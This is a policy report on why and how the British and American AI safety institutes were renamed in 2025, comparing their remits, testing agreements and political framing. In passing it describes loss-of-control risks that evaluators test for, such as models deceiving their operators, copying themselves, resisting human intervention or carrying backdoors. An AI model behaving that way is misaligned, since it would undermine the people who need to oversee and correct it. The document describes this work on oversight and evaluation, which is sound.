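# The Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes in 2025

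## What were the two institutes set up to do?

The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. The two governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, and there are at least three accounts of why. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what the two bodies were for before 2025, which ministers and officials had written down in some detail.

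### Safety, security and some related terms

Engineers use "safety" to mean freedom from intolerable risk, whether or not anyone intends harm. "Security" means protection against people who do intend harm, and "national security" means protecting the state and its citizens from them. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and the model leaves a penicillin allergy out of one summary, that is a safety problem but not a security problem, because nobody intended harm. If a criminal bypasses the same model's safeguards and gets working help with an attack on the hospital's computers, that is a safety problem because it endangers patients, and also a security problem because the criminal intended harm.

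The criminal's attack is also misuse, meaning harm that a person does using an AI model. Loss of control is harm that occurs because an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct it. It is hard to classify under the older terms, safety and security. The lack of a human attacker suggests safety, but the system may do some of the things an attacker does, such as deceiving the people who run it, so it could also plausibly count as security.

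A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance how much of a simulated cyber-attack it can complete. When an outside body runs such tests before a model's public release, this is usually called pre-deployment testing. A capability evaluation alone does not show whether a model is safe in the engineers' sense. To judge that, someone must also decide how much risk is too much and know something about the setting in which people will use the model.

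### Britain: from taskforce to institute

The British body had already changed its name twice before 2025. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a mainly economic purpose. (Foundation models are the large, broadly trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT.) The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of 24 April, promised "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of the technology. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, and they wanted the first pilots within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would put safety and reliability first, but her stated reason was that people and businesses needed to trust AI before they would adopt it.

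By September the emphasis had moved to risk, and the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the responsible minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", including systems that could endanger public safety and global security. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued for a public testing body. It warned that a model approaching human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that a model that gets better at biology could increase the threat from pathogens. It said a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework".

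Before it became an institute, the taskforce had already brought in both security officials and people who studied AI's effects on society, and its choices give a fair idea of the risks it had in mind. The first seven members of its advisory board included the deputy national security adviser, the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the chief scientific adviser for national security, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Its partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, was to lead work on cyber risk. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations".

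Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the government would publish the institute's functions and scope on 2 November, the second day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set these out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which is the baseline for judging later changes. The institute took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's research and evaluation work, while the department kept the jobs of finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability. Ministers still linked the institute's work to growth, because they expected safer AI to be adopted more widely.

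The UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly or unexpectedly. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do foundational research on AI safety, and share information among governments, companies, academics and the public. The case for having the state do this was that the companies that made the leading models did most of the evaluation themselves, so outsiders could not verify the results, and that national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

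For the early evaluations the department named four areas of interest:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, or what a model could add to the powers of a malicious person. The department listed "cyber-criminality, biological or chemical science", together with persuasion, large disinformation campaigns and the acquisition of weapons.
- **Societal impacts.** Here the evaluators were to study psychological effects, privacy harms and manipulation, and also "biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination". Some of this work would have to wait until after a model's release, when there would be usage data and reports of incidents.
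- **System safety and security**, which meant finding out how easily a determined person could break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- **Loss of control.** Evaluators would look for the ability to "deceive human operators, autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene", and perhaps for the ability to help build still more powerful systems.

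The department addressed bias again in its research plans, proposing tools to analyse training data and methods to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create.

In the same paper's working definitions, the department defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from people who would disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, a terrorist who gets help with a nerve agent from a chatbot is a problem of AI safety, so a later focus on terrorists and criminals would not by itself depart from what the institute first called safety. But the definition of safety also covered unintended "physical, psychological, social, or economic harms", and a government could drop many of these while keeping everything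 about terrorists.

Ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the UK AI Safety Institute could show a continuing need for it. They also gave the institute priority access to the government's new AI computing facilities. The institute hired quickly for a government body. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. By February 2024, the institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers, had begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities, and had appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead its work on societal impacts.

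The institute published its first results in May 2024, from an exercise on publicly available models the month before. The UK AI Security Institute lists the tests as covering cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The list recognisably includes three of the founding paper's four areas but omits societal impacts. One exercise is limited evidence, and Summerfield's appointment suggests that the institute had not abandoned the subject. Still, misuse and autonomy were already the most prominent subjects of its published testing nine months before the name changed.

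### The American institute

The US institute grew out of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its opening section lists "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", lost jobs, stifled competition and risks to national security as possible results of irresponsible use of AI. Two days later, his administration announced the institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says that it would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds privacy-preserving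 AI and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination to these tasks.

At this stage the American institute looked more like a standards office than the British one did, as one would expect of a body within NIST. Its 2024 strategic vision was general. NIST summarised it in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science, and neither principle specifies which harms matter most. In its first year the institute also gained a consortium of about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

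Testing became central to the US institute's work over the following months. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". It and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

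On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to lead the unclassified part of that testing, on risks relating to "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" and others as appropriate. The Department of Energy was responsible for nuclear risk, and the National Security Agency was to build up classified testing for offensive cyber threats. Any agency that tested AI systems had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year.

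He also set it a first assignment. Within 180 days it was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, and the tests were to cover four things in particular:

1. whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations;
2. whether it could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
3. whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
4. whether it could automate the making and deployment of other models with such abilities.

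The third and fourth items come close to what the British paper called loss of control, though Biden's staff did not use that phrase for them. The 180 days ended in late April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

The memorandum also covered bias and civil rights, but in weaker language. Testing was to address, "as appropriate", risks including those to "privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression". The institute also had to write guidance for developers on societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. None of this appears among the four abilities in the first assignment. Under the memorandum, bias was therefore part of the institute's work but not its main focus.

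The memorandum left each agency to evaluate AI systems that it might itself use for national security purposes, and stated that the institute's responsibilities did not extend to this. This exclusion matters to the argument about military AI because a good result from the institute was never formally a finding that a model was fit for intelligence analysis or for a weapon. The institute also had no formal say if a defence agency judged a model's fitness loosely.

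The institute did work with those agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired and announced on 20 November 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new evaluation methods and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The work was to cover nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last item seems slightly at odds with the exclusion in the memorandum. The two are compatible if the aim was to measure what a model might add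 to an adversary's forces. The institute did speak of preventing adversaries from misusing American technology, but it did not explain the item further. TRAINS continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

That same week the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. The network's founding document was a statement of intent that governments had signed in Seoul earlier that year. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) counted nine countries and the European Union as participants and gave the network's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety". The members also adopted a joint mission statement, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The Seoul meetings had also produced some agreement on the gravest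 dangers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year, the text that governments negotiated there singled out help with chemical and biological weapons and models' possible ability to evade human oversight.

### Testing by consent

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model, so access depended on companies agreeing to it. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and in November 2023 the UK government said only that it would seek the same for the UK institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe".

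The American arrangement was no stronger. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the August memoranda as not legally binding, and Biden made even the two-model assignment "subject to private sector cooperation". A developer that disliked its results could presumably have declined the next round, which is a reason for caution when either body reports good relations with the industry.

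People sometimes confuse the institute's work with the testing and reporting duties that Executive Order 14110 placed on AI companies. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to impose these duties. Companies had to submit test results to the government, but the institute had no power to demand a model and run its own tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and CIO Dive reports that the duty to submit safety tests ended the same day. This was the only legal obligation in the area, and it ended more than four months before the US institute was renamed, so its end was not an effect of the renaming.

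### Three readings of the change

According to the co-option thesis, AI developers and AI safety organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of safety with a weaker one that makes it easier for militaries to adopt AI. On this view, the renamings confirm a change that was already far along, because a government that has come to understand safety as a short list of dangerous capabilities loses little by calling it security. If the thesis is right, one would expect the institutes to work more closely with defence agencies and developers after 2025, and to use capability tests in place of any stated limit on tolerable risk.

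According to the realignment reading, governments renamed the institutes because their political priorities had changed, and the institutes' staff and the companies played a fairly small part. If this reading is right, subjects that ministers had come to dislike should disappear from the institutes' remits, with bias an obvious candidate in Washington, and the remits should change again when the politics does.

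On the continuity reading, the renamings relabeled work the institutes had done from the start. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute this way, dating its evaluations in "domains critical to national security and public safety" back to November 2023. The institute wrote the report after the name change, when it had some interest in appearing steady, so the list of tests from May 2024 is better evidence. If the continuity reading is right, we should see the same test domains after 2025 as before, similar agreements with companies, and no break in the research on loss of control.

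Testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks after 2025 would fit all three readings, because it was already part of both institutes' remits. What happened to work on bias, societal impacts and loss of control is more informative, as is any new role in deciding which AI systems the armed forces may use.

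## What did the British government change in February 2025, and what did it keep?

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. A few days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the main declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Over about ten days, Kyle and his department explained the change in a press release, a speech, a television interview, a letter to a parliamentary committee and a written statement to Parliament. These explanations differ slightly, mainly on whether anything besides the name had changed.

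### The press release

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyber-attacks had been in the institute's remit since 2023. Its founding paper had not mentioned fraud or child sexual abuse, which are more routine police matters.

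The institute was to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to work on these crimes. The only task officials described in any detail was research into ways to stop abusers from using AI to generate images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had said earlier that month they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images, and they expected the team's research to support the new law.

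The institute was also to assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It is unclear how new this partnership was. The press release described it as a future plan, but ten days later Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl on the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had planned in 2023 to draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community", so some link of this kind was part of the original design.

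Most of the criticism was of the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's founding paper had included bias but not freedom of speech. The closest subjects to freedom of speech in it were persuasion and large disinformation campaigns. Ministers may have meant to drop work on those subjects without naming them. If not, they were ruling out work that nobody had proposed.

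### "Won't change" and "reset"

In the press release, which also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic, Kyle promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". But officials also called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset", and said that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". The statement about founding principles concerns national policy, so it does not directly contradict Kyle. Still, it was odd to announce a reset while promising that the institute's work wouldn't change, especially given the exclusion of bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, published the same day, contrasts Kyle's promise with his department's statement on bias.

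Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the body since it was a taskforce, agreed with Kyle. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said in the release, and he called the criminal misuse team and the closer ties with the national security community "the next stage" of the same work.

Within ten days the government was saying that the new name described the institute's existing work more accurately than the old one. In his written statement of 24 February, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that security "will continue to be" a driving principle, where the press release had said "will become". He also said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He was blunter in a television interview that Brooksl reported for ITN, saying he was rebranding the institute because he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work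 we're actually doing". He said that in his months as secretary of state he had seen it look for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities in new models.

Kyle could be right about this and still rule out work on bias if the institute had already more or less stopped doing it. His use of the present tense in Munich suggests he believed it had. He told the conference that the institute's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" and "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". This describes existing practice, whereas "will not focus" in the press release sounds like an instruction. The record of the institute's earlier work on bias shows that what it had published by then only partly fits his description.

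### What the press release left out

The press release does not mention loss of control, and Meyer (2025) drew the natural conclusion. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, he wrote in Fortune that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok" and that it was no longer watching for societal risks.

He was wrong about loss of control, although he could not have known that from the release. In the speech itself, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He said that losing oversight and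 control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the warning about the models themselves and said that Britain must not ignore such risks, but he left out the words about catastrophe. The press release had not mentioned loss of control, but the speech had done so on the first day, so Kyle did not add it in response to the criticism. Why officials kept it out of the release is unknown, though they may simply have wanted a short message about crime and national security.

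Kyle had also already announced in Munich the letter's other apparent addition, an instruction to help lead the testing of models from any country, whether "open or closed". (Developers of open models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access.) The government had included open-source systems in its plans for the institute in 2023, so the new element was the emphasis on the country of origin. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but said that Britain had to scrutinise all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin", and he had opened his speech with the surprise caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He did not name China as the reason for the instruction, though it seems the most likely one. He also did not explain how the institute, which depends on companies' consent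 for early access, would get it from a closed developer in a rival state.

He also said that the government could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with allies. The previous government had promised more openness. Announcing the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain would make its work "available to the world". The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the institute had already warned in February 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and restrict material related to national security.

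The institute's powers did not change. Kyle assured the conference that testing was neither "a barrier to market access" nor "a blocker to innovation", which fits the founding decision that the institute would take no responsibility for releases. The institute's research on safeguards evidently continued, because he reported that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attempts to evade its safeguards.

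Kyle's letter to Onwurah said who would now deal with bias, which neither the press release nor the speech had done. Meyer had asked the government the same question and had received no reply by the time he published. Kyle wrote that his department was handling bias and freedom of speech through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which he described as making sure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither involves government scientists testing the newest models for bias, so nobody seems to have taken over that job, which the founding paper had given to the institute.

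### The remit before and after

The table compares the founding paper with the press release and the letter, one risk area at a time.

| Risk area | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, founding paper, November 2023 | UK government, press release, 14 February 2025 | Kyle, letter, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Part of "dual-use capabilities" | Use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons | Same as the press release |
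| Cyber | "Cyber-criminality", also under dual-use capabilities | Cyber-attacks | Same as the press release |
| Crime and child sexual abuse material | Cyber-criminality only; no mention of fraud or child sexual abuse | Fraud and child sexual abuse; new team with the Home Office | Same as the press release |
| Societal impacts | One of four evaluation areas, including psychological effects, privacy and trust in institutions | No mention, apart from bias and freedom of speech | No mention, apart from bias and freedom of speech |
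| Bias | Biased outputs and systemic discrimination, under societal impacts | Outside the institute's focus | Outside its focus; a matter for other DSIT programmes |
| Loss of control | One of four evaluation areas, including deception and self-replication | No mention | Risks "from the models themselves", which Britain "cannot afford to ignore" |

The government kept the chemical, biological and cyber risks listed in the table, with slightly blunter wording. It also kept loss of control, although the middle column is blank for that risk.

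The crime team was new in February 2025, but the concern behind it was older. In the speech announcing the institute, Sunak had warned, among other dangers of AI, that criminals could exploit it for "fraud, or even child sexual abuse". He did not give the institute a unit to work on either. The 2025 change made crime a specific assignment, shared with the Home Office.

Bias is the only item in the table that the government expressly dropped. Other societal impacts are harder to classify, because neither the release nor the letter mentions any except freedom of speech. The release also omitted loss of control, so leaving a topic out doesn't show that the government decided to drop it. The UK AI Security Institute's description of its research under the new name gives AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society as examples, but not bias. Ministers have tended to give a shorter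 list and have been less ready than the institute to mention societal research. When Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question in the House of Lords that October, she named cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. She introduced these with "including", so she may have left out societal research only for brevity.

### Was the focus on security from the start?

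How far the table supports Hogarth's claim depends partly on what he meant by security. He presumably meant protecting the public from people who would use AI to harm them. In that sense, the chemical, biological and cyber rows support his claim. So do the threats and security officials named in the first report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the tests listed in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which left out societal impacts. His claim is false if he was using the founding paper's narrow sense, the protection of AI systems themselves, because such protection was only part of one of the four evaluation areas.

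Kyle used "security" even more broadly. His letter moved from "the security risks of today" to those of tomorrow, and then to risks from the models themselves, which implied that loss of control is a security matter even when no human attacker is involved. By that definition, three of the four areas in the founding paper were about security, and Hogarth looks nearly right. But the definition covers almost everything except societal impacts, so his claim then means only that societal impacts were never the main subject.

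Societal harms were certainly part of the work under Hogarth's leadership. In its second report, in October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating social harms, and that it would demonstrate four areas of risk at the Bletchley summit, including societal harm. The UK government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, defines the institute's task as exploring all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Hogarth's statement in the release is about advancing AI safety and responsible development, and does not mention security.

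The institute had also studied bias directly, in an experiment it presented at the summit (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personality traits. They then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and had a language model, playing the teenager's friend, recommend a career. They chose careers because such advice could affect what a person later earns. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time when the parents were affluent. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

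The institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluations, so these figures are weak evidence about language models in general. But they show that its staff were measuring bias at the start. Kyle's remark about "deciding what counts as bias" seems rather beside the point, since researchers can measure a gap of this kind without settling what society should call it.

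Even so, the same document gives some support to the view that bias was becoming less of a priority before Labour came to power. The institute set out four workstreams for testing models before release: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Misuse meant chemical, biological and cyber risks specifically. The description of societal impacts covered how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, but did not mention bias. The institute said it would build on the careers experiment, but with a particular focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. By February 2024, it had narrowed its plans in roughly the direction Kyle would announce a year later.

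However, the institute had not abandoned the subject. According to Meyer, it had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce societal biases when used in transport or emergency services. In November 2024, after evaluating 16 models in its first year, the institute said that its tests targeted the capabilities that would cause it "most concern", and it still included "the impacts on society" among them. Hogarth's claim therefore accurately describes which risks got the most attention. Kyle's claim that the team had "always focussed" on the priorities in the new name is harder to defend, because only three months earlier the institute had publicly described broader priorities.

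## What did the US government change in June 2025, and what did it keep?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Peter Kyle had replaced "safety" with "security" in the British institute's name in February, but Lutnick's new name included neither word. Most of what he asked the center to do concerns national security, although its name might suggest a return to ordinary standards work.

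The administration seems to have chosen the name late. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on 29 May, five days before the announcement, reported that officials planned to keep "safety" in the title. One of the outlet's sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. The late change can count against the realignment reading, because some officials were apparently still willing to use the word, or for it, because somebody then removed it.

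### The six tasks

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, and uses "national security" four times. Lutnick kept the centre inside NIST and listed six tasks for it. The fairest comparison for these tasks is the institute's remit at the end of 2024, which came from the announcement of November 2023, the strategic vision of May 2024 and Biden's memorandum of October 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the vision's three goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around it.

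| Task in Lutnick's statement | Closest task before 2025 | Kept, narrowed or new |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards | Standards for safety, security and testing; spreading the practices of AI safety | Narrowed: the guidelines are for security only |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified testing for risks to national security | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and system autonomy | Kept, but with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
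| Assessing American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition | Nothing comparable | New |
| Looking for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Nothing comparable; the concern was adversaries' misuse of American models | New |
| Developing and running evaluations with other agencies | The TRAINS Taskforce | Kept |
| Guarding against foreign regulation of American technology; ensuring US dominance of international standards | Cooperation with other governments' institutes | New |

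The testing of American models changed very little. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged at the time that the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same". Lutnick described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role Biden had already given the institute. The partner agencies were also mostly the same. Lutnick added the White House's science office and the intelligence community as a whole, and did not name the National Institutes of Health, which had joined TRAINS in 2024.

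Lutnick limited the guidelines to security, so they would normally not cover a purely accidental failure, such as the hospital model's missed allergy. The voluntary standards could still cover one, because he did not limit those to security.

The main new element was the attention to other countries' AI. In 2024 the institute worried about what an adversary might do with an American model. Now the centre was also to examine adversaries' own models, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for bad behaviour. That is security work, but the centre was also to assess the state of international competition, which is closer to economic intelligence. A foreign model could matter to that assessment because it was cheap and popular, even if it wasn't dangerous. Lutnick also expected the centre to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of his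 department that administers export controls, though he did not say on what.

The instruction to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad departs furthest from the old remit. International standards set out how companies should build and test a product, so when a country's methods become the standard, its companies avoid the cost of adapting. A technical body can help by supplying those methods. But the institute had worked with other governments on a shared science of AI safety, and that may be harder while it represents American companies' interests against the same governments.

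### Lutnick's two uses of "national security"

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But in the next sentence he said the centre would make sure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

It is hard to identify the limits he was removing. The institute had worked only with companies' consent, and their one legal duty, to report test results, had ended in January. The centre lost no powers in June because it had none. In *National security and the AI Action Plan*, the law firm Steptoe notes that the centre cannot publish regulations.

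In this passage, Lutnick may have been objecting mainly to "censorship". Biden's order had listed bias and disinformation among the dangers of AI, and Lutnick may have meant that his predecessors used security as an excuse to police speech. If so, he objected to what the old standards covered and could consistently want other standards for weapons and cyber-attacks. The administration's later complaints about "social engineering agendas" in AI make this interpretation fairly plausible.

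Lutnick promised that the centre would ensure systems met the new standards without limiting innovators. It cannot ensure compliance if the standards are voluntary, because a developer can release a model despite a bad test result, and binding standards would limit innovators. He also asked the centre to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, which makes it partly a promoter of the industry whose products it tests. The British government had separated promotion from testing in 2023.

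### What is a "demonstrable" risk?

When the centre tests for threats to national security, it is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The corresponding list in Biden's memorandum is "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy". Both lists are about unclassified testing and begin with the same three items in the same order, so Lutnick's staff probably worked from the memorandum. If so, they removed "system autonomy" and added "demonstrable".

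Lutnick did not define "demonstrable," but he probably meant that a test can show the capability behind a risk. For example, evaluators can measure how much a model helps someone with the steps of making a pathogen. He can hardly have meant only harms that had already happened, because his list includes biosecurity, and in June 2025 a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help was still a prediction.

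Under that definition, some of what people fear about loss of control is demonstrable. Evaluators can put a model in a closed environment and see whether it copies itself to another machine or deceives its supervisor. They cannot show in advance that people outside the laboratory would be unable to stop such a system. An official who disliked the subject could therefore leave it out as speculative, while one who took it seriously could test for these abilities without breaching Lutnick's instruction. The words "such as" also mean that the list is not exhaustive.

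Bias is demonstrable, as the British institute showed in 2023 with its experiment on career advice for teenagers. It falls outside the American centre's testing because of the other condition in the same task, that the capabilities may pose risks to national security. Loss of control could in principle fail either condition, though a system that its operators cannot correct would presumably be a national security problem if it were capable enough.

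Later official texts do not settle the matter. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, says the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which is almost the opposite of focusing on demonstrable ones. But this was an aim for the government as a whole, and nobody assigned it to the centre. On testing frontier models, the plan refers to dangers that may arise "in the near future". Its examples are cyber-attacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities", and it again leaves out autonomy.

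The White House plan also recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, would lead it in collaboration with the centre and the National Science Foundation. Officials said that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and in other settings "where lives are at stake", but they did not explain what they meant by control. Six months later, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a staff briefing for a House Science Committee hearing, explained it as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". Its list of the centre's tasks omits the word "demonstrable" and the opposition to foreign regulation.

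This is some evidence, though not strong, that people in Washington saw keeping control of AI as part of the centre's work. A committee's interpretation does not bind an executive agency, and research on control differs from testing models for signs of its loss. The original wording also remained in use. In August 2026 the centre's published information still referred to "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and NIST kept the task list almost word for word when the centre changed its name again. The centre's managers and their superiors were therefore largely free to decide whether to test for loss of control.

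### What the AI Action Plan added

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, a White House plan recommended that the centre take on much more work. The plan had no budget attached, so it is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what the centre could do.

Some of them repeat Lutnick's list with more detail. The centre was to lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, now including radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with agencies that had the relevant expertise. It was also to assess adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The White House wanted the centre to take on an unusual role for part of a measurement agency, helping the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and two White House offices gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

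Another task was to study Chinese models for their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate. This is in effect a test for biased outputs. An evaluator might ask a model about a politically sensitive event in several ways and compare the answers. Under the same plan, NIST was to remove diversity and misinformation from its general guidance on AI risk. The administration was therefore willing to have government scientists measure bias, but it chose a different kind of bias and other countries' models. That supports the realignment reading more directly than Lutnick's six tasks, which do not mention bias.

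Several recommendations brought the centre closer to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies:

- to help write technical standards for high-security data centres that would run military and intelligence AI;
- to work with the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and others on helping American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders;
- to advise the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on a standard for AI assurance, meaning the process by which intelligence agencies satisfy themselves that a system is fit to use.

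The advice on assurance matters most for the co-option thesis. Biden had kept the institute out of agencies' evaluations of their own national security systems. The White House now proposed to consult the centre on the assurance standard, though the intelligence director's office would write it. In the same plan, the White House asked NIST and the centre to publish guidelines so that federal agencies could run "their own evaluations" for their own missions. Agencies would still make the individual decisions, and the centre would gain some influence over how they made them but no power to refuse a system.

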